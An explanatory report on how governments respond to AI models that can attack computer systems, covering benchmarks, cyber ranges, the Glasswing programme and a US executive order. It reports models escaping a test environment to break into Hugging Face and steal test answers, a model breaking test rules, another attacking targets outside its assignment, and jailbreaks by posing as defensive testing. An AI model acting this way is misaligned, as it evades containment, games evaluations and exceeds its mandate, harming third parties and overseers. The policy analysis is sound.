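# How governments respond to AI models that can help attack computer systems, with China as a case

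## What these models can do and what governments can do about them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People use these models to write, reason and program, and a model that programs well can also find flaws in other people's code. Since late 2025, the strongest models have found security flaws that human reviewers had missed for decades, written working attacks that exploit them, and carried out most of the steps of a break-in with little supervision. Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to help with, or carry out, unauthorised access to computer systems.

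Governments care about these models because they can help attack critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would harm a whole society, such as power, payments, hospitals and telecommunications. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a small number of firms in the United States and China build the most capable models. Most governments therefore have to learn what a model can do from a private company outside their jurisdiction, and even the United States and China face models built in the other country.

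### A flaw, from discovery to patch

Nearly all software contains mistakes, and those that let an outsider misuse it are called vulnerabilities. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. A patch is the correction that the software's maker sends out. A vulnerability is called a zero-day until the maker has learned of it and had time to fix it, and during that period users have no patch to install.

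OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, runs firewalls and other critical equipment. For 27 years its code contained a vulnerability that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Early in 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from the US developer Anthropic, found the flaw. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the model, includes it as an example. An exploit for this flaw would be anything that deliberately triggers the crash. Anthropic told OpenBSD's maintainers, who patched the code, and the flaw was no longer a zero-day. The patch protects only the machines whose owners install it.

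The age of the flaw matters as much as its effect. Another of Anthropic's examples, in the video software FFmpeg, went undetected for 16 years, although automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times. A lot of bad code has been protected because few people have the skill to find such flaws, and a model that anyone can run in thousands of copies removes that protection.

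### Closed models, open weights and safeguards

Whether a developer can withdraw a dangerous ability after release depends on how it supplied the model. Customers use a closed model through its maker's service, so the maker can refuse requests, watch for abuse and shut accounts. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its weights (the numbers the model learned in training), so anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that once an open-weight model is released, users can remove its protections and nobody can recall it. AISI also credits open weights with benefits, including private hosting, adaptation to special tasks and some kinds of safety research.

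Developers' safeguards against misuse include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking who holds an account. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tested its GPT-6 Astra model on a set of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of these requests, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one jailbreak in twelve still worked on the company's own test set. A persistent attacker can keep trying, so developers also monitor use and check accounts. OpenAI holds accounts that it rates as higher risk to a stricter limit.

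### Dual use

Safeguards are harder to build because attack and defence mostly look the same. The same search finds a flaw whether someone then fixes it or exploits it. New Zealand's cyber security agency, NCSC NZ, writes in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that efficient discovery of vulnerabilities helps software developers but also lets malicious actors exploit systems faster and on a larger scale.

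Developers conclude from this that they should keep building and releasing such models because defenders need them. The argument is convenient for companies that sell the models, but the repaired OpenBSD flaw shows that it has some merit. Its weakness is timing, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, tell the maintainer, wait for a patch, and then install it on every machine that needs it. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that AI-enabled attacks would therefore probably grow. The journalist Alexander Martin, who reported the warning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), also noted that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since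 June, while nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. The model did the rest, which Anthropic estimated at 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It carried out several operations per second, a pace no human team could sustain.

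Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, though the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, reporting login details that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its claims by hand, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

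All of this information comes from one company, which could see only the use of its own model. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is estimated from the pace and volume of requests, and it measures how the work was divided between the model and its operators, not how much damage the model added. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that the group's tools were unsophisticated and mostly free to download; the coordination and volume were new. That is still a serious change, since skilled labour had been one of the main costs of such a campaign. The episode also shows dual use in practice, because the operators got Claude to help for a while by presenting their work as defensive security testing. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the organisations affected and shared what it knew with the authorities over the following ten days.

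### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not make generally available. The company wrote that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written exploits for many of them without human guidance. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before others had comparable models. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

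Outsiders could not check most of the thousands of findings at the time because Anthropic withheld details that could help attackers exploit unpatched flaws. It published technical details of some flaws that already had patches. For many others it posted a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets readers confirm later that the company had the details when it posted the hash.

Anthropic first guessed that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview. On 5 May, less than a month after the announcement, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had come close to Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, also noted that China's 360 Digital Security Group had reported significant progress with its own flaw-finding system.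 The commentary concluded that capabilities like those of Mythos were likely to spread and that containing one model would not prevent this, a conclusion that later events have supported.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reported that partners in the project's defensive work had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It also added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the project, and many of these organisations work in power, water, healthcare and communications. The main delays now came from confirming, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. Anthropic also acknowledged that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model this capable.

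Under Glasswing, a private company, Anthropic, decided which banks, software makers and utilities would get to repair their systems first, and this explains much of what governments did next. Anthropic was in talks with US officials but made the choice itself. In June the US government took away some of that choice by ordering Anthropic to get export licences before supplying its two most advanced models to foreigners. In the same month the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. Limited access has since become a standing arrangement. In October Anthropic reorganised its programme for security professionals into three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

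### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. The company recorded more than 17,000 events from the intruder's activity, but did not know whose model the intruder had used.

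Five days later OpenAI (2026) said the models responsible were its own. It had been internally testing the cyber capability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, and had reduced the models' refusals to measure the most they could do. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to take the solutions to the test. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". A week later it added that the models had also used a few accounts on other services, and that it had cut off access to the prototype.

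Much of the press wrote that the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that this wording excuses the people responsible, because OpenAI staff switched off safeguards and then failed to isolate the environment where they had done so, while the models pursued the kind of task they had been set. They are right about containment, but the task was to solve the problems, and stealing the answers was cheating, as OpenAI itself described it. OpenAI's plans therefore include improving the models' alignment (training them to act as their makers intend) as well as tightening isolation and monitoring. Martin reported that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer, in most cases by basic means.

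The dual-use problem also hindered the victim's investigation. When Hugging Face asked leading closed models to analyse the intruder's log, their filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack material and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines. It added that this was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. In a statement carried in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for broad access to AI for every defender. His position is unsurprising, since Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but the filters did block its requests. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for defenders.

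### What governments can do, and when

A model goes through training, internal testing, release and use. Once an open-weight model is released, copies of it remain in circulation that nobody controls. What a government can achieve depends on the stage at which it intervenes.

| Lever | What it involves | Who acts | Point in the model's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Testing how well a model attacks software and simulated networks | AISI in Britain, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US, developers, outside testing firms | Before release if the developer shares the model, otherwise once it is public |
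| See early | Getting hold of a model before the public does | Test bodies and security agencies, by agreement with the developer or by law | Between training and release |
| Restrict | Limiting use to approved users or countries | Developers, and export-control authorities such as the US Commerce Department | At release and afterwards, for closed models |
| Defend | Finding and patching flaws, and detecting intrusions | Software makers, infrastructure operators, cyber agencies, financial regulators | Ideally before release, and continuously after it |
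| Regulate release | Setting conditions for putting a model on the market or publishing its weights | Legislatures, and regulators such as the Cyberspace Administration of China | Before release; with open weights there is no later chance |
| Negotiate | Agreeing with other states on tests, warnings or limits | Heads of government, foreign ministries, allied agencies | At any point |

Some of these measures work without the developer's consent and others do not, which matters most when the developer is in another country. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented a model called Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that deadline. The UK and US governments could test the model and warn their own companies about it, but they had no power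 over whether Moonshot published it. Once the weights are out, their main remaining option is defence.

Domestic law was also limited when the year began. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, found that most management of AI risk was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write some practices into law. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench a useless measure, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed. It also reports that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

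Another gap is that most of the levers in the table are tied to a model's release. A rule that begins at release would not have applied to the prototype in the July incident, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies publish models and too little to how companies run and contain them.

### Capability at the end of 2026

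In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder test on a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately built way in. Both OpenAI models broke through in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident, never broke through. AISI had switched off the safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, but not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

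Other assessments reach similar conclusions. The testing firm Irregular worked with OpenAI on a set of 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also the first OpenAI model that the company has placed at the "Critical" level of its own cyber risk scale, according to Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, gave its verdict in the title of a 2026 publication, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

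In July AISI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and its newest results suggest that the gap has broadly held since. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, now performs about as well on AISI's new test networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. If the lag stays the same, then in the first half of 2027 anyone with enough hardware will be able to run a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra without safeguards.

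Actual attacks have lagged behind the tests. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported at the start of November that large vendors were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the rise largely to the spread of ready-made attack software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The two reports are compatible because the attackers were exploiting old, familiar weaknesses, and the newly discovered flaws had little to do with the rise.

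That pattern supports the reassuring view that Woodward and Rogoyski held in August, that AI lets attackers exploit existing gaps on a larger scale but does not yet get them into well-maintained systems. This still seems right about the real attacks that agencies have seen. It now looks wrong about what the models can do, since the July incident involved previously unknown flaws and AISI's December test involved a network with no planted weakness. The attacks that the NCSC counted in the autumn also began before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available to download.

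## Measuring how well a model can attack computer systems

To measure offensive cyber capability, a tester gives a model a goal, access to a computer and a budget, and lets it work on its own. The model cannot operate a computer by itself, so software called a harness or scaffold runs its commands and returns the results. Testers usually set the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The goal is something a program can check, such as finding a hidden string of text that the model can reach only by breaking in.

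The tests range from a single puzzle to a simulated company network. AISI and CAISI use tests of several sizes because a model that solves every puzzle may still fail on a network.

### Single tasks

AISI has 96 "narrow" tasks, each of which tests one skill, such as finding flaws, attacking websites, breaking weak cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, uses 70 of them so that it can compare new models with old ones. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten, and 8 require more than ten. A model gets five attempts at each task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

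On AISI's expert tasks in April, Claude Mythos Preview scored 68.6 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites these scores as a sign of how quickly the ability spread. They show that two companies reached the same level within weeks of each other, though a gap of under three points on so few tasks does not show which model is better. AISI's explanation, according to the news site The Decoder, is that attack ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, developers cannot avoid it just by leaving hacking out of the training.

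AISI also uses these tasks to estimate the pace of progress. It rates each task by the time a human expert would need, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the estimated doubling time for this length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The length would grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the earlier rate and 5.9 at the later one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

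Nobody can say by how much, because the tasks had become too easy for the models. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI had deliberately kept the token budget low. For well over half the tasks, the time a human would need is an expert's guess. The estimate up to February is more reliable. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out, and results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on ordinary software work, imply 4.2 months.

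How hard a task is for people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. When Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware, the model succeeded on 14 per cent of the challenges rated Easy and 17 per cent of those rated Hard. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges (39 per cent) than on Medium ones (30 per cent), though neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. A regulator who assumes that a model rated "expert level" can do every easier task will sometimes be wrong.

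### Writing exploits

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures only how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Each of its 41 tasks gives the model a real vulnerability in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model earns credit for partial progress, which is graded in 16 steps, according to the trade publication TechInformed. The highest step is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The grading distinguishes a model that can only crash the browser from one that can take control of it, which could be the start of a break-in.

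The benchmark covers one piece of software and gives the model the flaw, so a high score does not show that the model could have found the flaw or used the exploit inside a company's network. The model may also succeed without using that flaw. *GLM-5.3*, a review of cyber benchmarks by the consultancy noze, describes a study of exploit tests in which models used the intended vulnerability in 36.4 to 83.1 per cent of their successes, depending on the model, and some other bug in the rest. The benchmark's designers would treat this as an error to correct, but an exploit that uses a different bug is still a threat to defenders.

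Scores on ExploitBench have also risen quickly. The leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent in July, and Gooding reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent in September. The benchmark can still rank weaker models, but it cannot measure any improvement on Astra.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network where testers can measure attack ability without harming real systems. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The attack has 32 steps, starts from a foothold inside the network, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each step depends on earlier ones. Isolated tasks lack this dependence, as Irregular argues in *CyScenarioBench*, which presents the firm's own multi-stage scenarios.

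In March 2026 no public model had finished the simulated company attack that the NCSC described, an AISI test range called "The Last Ones". Over 18 months the best models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half the steps, at about £65 an attempt, according to the summary in Woodward and Rogoyski. In April Mythos Preview finished the range in three runs out of ten. Axios reported that GPT-5.5 later finished it in two out of ten. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in six runs out of ten and AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", in three out of ten.

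AISI records how far a model gets as well as whether it finishes. When a run stalls, the model may lack the skill for a particular step, or it may have lost track of a plan that runs to tens of millions of tokens. AISI says it cannot tell from its records which of these is the cause. Results also improve with a larger token budget, probably even beyond the 100 million tokens that AISI allows per run, so each range score applies only to the budget used.

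### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI had about a week to test Kimi K3 before they reported in July, and they could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. They ran ExploitBench and The Last Ones. In the results NIST published, Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models on both.

| Measure | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model | Kimi K3 | Most capable US closed models |
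|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Runs that finished The Last Ones | not given | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The 76 per cent comes from The Decoder, which read it from the chart in the assessment. The gap in code execution is the clearest finding. If the 41 tasks were a random sample of similar flaws, a score of zero would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9 per cent and a score of 20 with a rate between a third and two thirds, so the two ranges are far apart.

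Kimi K3's single completed run of The Last Ones mattered because anyone would soon be able to download the model, while the four models that had finished it before were all closed. Kimi K3's safeguards had also not stopped it from attempting any of the attacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of the firm's multi-stage scenarios, on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. But it solved none of Irregular's challenges on real systems.

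### What ten runs can prove

If a model has a fixed chance of finishing the range on each run, ten runs give only a rough estimate of that chance. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95 per cent interval, which leaves out values that would make the observed result very unlikely.

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 per cent. The lower end is the rate at which a model would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, found by solving 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025. The upper end is the rate at which it would have the same chance of succeeding no more than once.

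| Result on The Last Ones | Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3 to 45% |
| GPT-5.5, April | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| Best closed model in the Kimi K3 assessment | 7 of 10 | 35 to 93% |

Two models can differ in ability even if their intervals overlap, so comparing them requires a separate test. Under the standard Fisher's exact test, two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as one and six about 6 times in 100, and at least as uneven as one and seven about 2 times in 100. Kimi K3 was therefore very probably weaker than the leaders, which the step counts and ExploitBench results also support. There is much weaker evidence for the apparent doubling between the two versions of Mythos Preview, because two equally good models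 would produce a split at least as uneven as three and six more than a third of the time.

More runs would narrow these intervals at little cost. AISI estimated that a full run costs roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model's success rate is below 5 per cent, a tester needs 59 runs without a success, which would cost about $5,000 at $85 each. Time and access to the model are scarcer than money, as the hurried week with Kimi K3 illustrates. But more runs on The Last Ones would only reduce the uncertainty due to chance, and would not show whether the model would succeed as often on another network.

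An attacker can also run a model repeatedly. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 90 per cent chance of at least one success in 22 tries. If nobody defending the network notices the failures, a low success rate mainly raises the cost of the attack.

### GLM-5.3 and the choice of test

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, after a two-week delay for extra safety testing. In October, the firm Irregular found that the model could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. The model refused none of the offensive tasks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters story, compared this with GPT-6 Astra's nine out of ten, though the tests were not identical.

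Counting whether a model succeeds "at least once" is a generous measure, because every extra attempt gives it another chance. Irregular reports that Astra's average success rate on its scenario benchmark was 59 per cent, which sounds much less alarming than nine out of ten. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers had told it not to. It got correct answers by breaking the rules of the test, so a tester who checked only the answers would have credited it with skill it had not shown.

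How far GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models depends heavily on the test. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's figures for three benchmarks, and Anthropic has published its own comparison.

| Test | Who reported it | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, reproducing known vulnerabilities | Z.ai | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
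| Working attacks, as a share of attempts | Anthropic | 12% | 14% |
| ExploitBench | Z.ai | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in six-hour runs | Z.ai | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) |

On one of these tests GLM-5.3 is level with Mythos, and on another it does about half as well. NIST estimated an overall lag of about four months behind leading US systems. Such estimates average very different gaps, but they are not arbitrary. In July AISI found the earlier GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, and CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities comparable to those of the same model. But on AISI's ranges, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5.

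### The software around the model

All these scores measure a model and a harness working together. Riegler and colleagues argue that governments treat them as properties of the model alone, and so restrict only part of what produces the danger. Their example is the US order of June 2026 against Anthropic's two most advanced models. According to Anthropic, the order followed a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic also says that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

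To separate the two contributions, the researchers planted nine vulnerabilities in a program of about 550 lines and searched for them with a small model, which has 1.2 billion parameters compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. The harness added conventional security tools, including pattern searches, hand-written test inputs and a detector for memory errors. The whole system found all nine vulnerabilities in about four minutes on a laptop. Without the hand-made parts, the same model triggered none of the nine and correctly identified the faulty line for two.

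The experiment shows that a combined score can be badly misleading about a model, but not that a good harness makes a weak model strong. The researchers acknowledge that they had tuned the harness against those same nine flaws through five versions, and the model found almost nothing that the conventional tools had missed. They never varied the size of the model, and they do not claim that systems matter more than models.

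Better evidence comes from work with stronger models. Riegler and colleagues cite AgentFlow, a system that searches automatically for better harnesses. Its developers report that, with the same model, success on an 89-task benchmark ranged from 20 to 80 per cent depending on the harness. AgentFlow also used an open-weight model to find ten zero-days in a widely used browser. The vendor confirmed all ten, but the search took seven days on 192 specialised processors.

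Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2 scored 77.2 per cent on the CyberGym test, according to the model reseller EvoLink. The Chinese security company NSFOCUS ran the same model inside its own system and scored 93.6 per cent. That 16-point difference is more than twice the gain Z.ai got from moving to GLM-5.3. The two companies may have set up the test differently in other ways, but a buyer comparing models by these scores could easily pick the wrong one.

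Defenders of model-level rules reply that a good harness takes expertise. The one in Riegler's experiment took months to design and required detailed knowledge of software flaws, and the small model was useless without it. They argue that restricting the strongest models therefore still holds back ordinary attackers. Riegler and colleagues agree about ordinary attackers, but say the policy is aimed at states and organised criminals, who have the expertise. They add that anyone can use a harness once somebody publishes it.

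Later events have supported their last point. Martin reported that the ready-made software behind the autumn's rise in attacks was originally built for authorised security testing, though the NCSC added that it gave the typical attacker no new capability. Published harnesses have therefore removed much of the labour from simple attacks, but there is less evidence that they can replace a frontier model in difficult ones.

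The model also matters, since GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, AISI's range from December, while both Astra models did. Riegler and colleagues call restrictions on models necessary, though insufficient. They want developers to publish each capability score as a lower bound and to state the harness and budget behind it. They would also require anyone who assembles a harness and reports or relies on its results to assess the whole system. EU law has no clear category for that role. They concede that uncertainty about what a model could do with a better harness is also the best argument for holding the model back. This concession matters because a government can sometimes delay a model but has no practical way to stop people from writing software around it.

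### Testing with the safeguards off

AISI and CAISI ran the US models in the Kimi K3 comparison with their safeguards disabled, so those scores, like the ones from Zero Energy, reflect more capability than an ordinary customer could get. Safeguards on an open-weight model hardly limit what users can get from it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again until it complied.

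The same table shows that Kimi K3 was far behind in raw ability. The model may still have been ahead in ability that a criminal could use without having to defeat any filters, but nobody tested that comparison.

Testing it would mean measuring safeguards, which has its own problems. In another experiment, Riegler and colleagues had small models send 225 jailbreak attempts each to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both now outdated. An AI grader judged that Claude had complied in 40 per cent of cases, but a human reader found nothing usable in any of them, because the grader had often counted neatly structured refusals as compliance. For GPT-4o, the AI grader's figure was 60.9 per cent and the human reader's was 45.8 per cent. A rule that rejected any model the AI grader scored above 30 per cent would have rejected both, despite the large difference the human reader found. There was only one human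 reader, but three automated graders using a published rubric also rated GPT-4o as clearly more harmful.

Capability scores also don't measure what a model does without being asked. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in simulated security tests with the filters off, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a government has reason to want to know how often a model does this, as well as its capability scores.

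### From a range to a defended network

The Last Ones has a deliberate route to the goal, no security staff, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, so its results overstate how well models can attack real systems. In March the NCSC observed that AI attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, a weakness that a range without alarms cannot measure.

Zero Energy provided less of that help, as it had stronger controls and no planted route. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before a technical fault unrelated to the model stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs put its true success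 rate on this range above about 74 per cent, so luck is not a serious explanation. Thesis9 cautions that no security team was watching and that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start.

The largest unknown in these tests is how much a security team would change the results. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges. There is some evidence that well-run systems contain the kind of mistake these models look for. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of its own research platform, which has real defences, and found several faults, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Because AISI was searching its own system and nobody was trying to stop it, the exercise provides little evidence of how well models can avoid detection. But it weakens the objection that the ranges have unrealistically many vulnerabilities.

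### What threshold a regulator could defend

A law that covers models above a certain level of ability needs a threshold, and ten test runs are too few to show reliably whether a model meets it. If the law applied to any model that finished a given range at least once in ten runs, a model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would fail all ten, and so escape the law, about one time in three. If the threshold were five successes in ten, a model with a true rate of 60 per cent would fall short about one time in six. The law could then treat two equally able models differently, which their developers could fairly question.

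Developers avoid the problem by defining their thresholds in words. OpenAI's "Critical" level, as Mathrubhumi (2026) describes it, means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws across hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance. Such a definition remains usable after models score 100 per cent on a benchmark, but OpenAI, which sells the model, has to judge whether the model meets it. The United States uses a classified benchmark for its own threshold and China has also developed a benchmark, so the two governments could judge the same model differently.

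The data would support two thresholds. A single success on a realistic range could be enough to trigger more testing and a warning to defenders, because a false alarm at that point means spending a few thousand dollars and accepting some delay. Restricting a model should require repeated success on several ranges, a stated harness and budget, and a clear gain over what people can already download. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks applies the last condition by giving a score of zero where a public tool achieves the same result with similar effort. With open-weight models, a government that waits for the stronger evidence may find that the weights are already public.

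Wherever a law set the threshold, it would have to let someone replace the test. A threshold tied to the test The Last Ones would have applied to no model in March 2026, one in early April and at least five by late July, including one that was about to become free to download.

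## Seeing a model before it is released

To apply any threshold before release, a government needs access to the model while the developer still controls who can use it. The United States and Britain ask developers for that access. The European Union requires developers to test their own models and report what they find. Several members of the US Congress want a regulator that could stop a release.

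### Access by agreement

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Commerce Department agency. Under agreements that predate the events of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic give NIST their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that these agreements left out some frontier developers and included no provision for telling the public about the tests. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to share early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

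Britain's AISI also relies on developers' consent, which is how it could test Mythos Preview, a model the public could not use. Cooperation helps testers because a willing developer can supply a version with its safeguards off. But neither body can insist on seeing a model or stop its release.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave US agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of cyber capability and a voluntary procedure for showing the government any model that might pass it. The text, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out four steps:

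1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, determines the threshold after consulting other officials. A model that passes it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development passes.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
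4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order does not limit the length of the partners' head start. The threshold covers only cyber capability, so a model that is dangerous in some other way could fall outside it.

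Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Developers can decline without penalty. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that cooperates could not use it to hold officials to the 30 days. A separate part of the order sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

### The shelved draft

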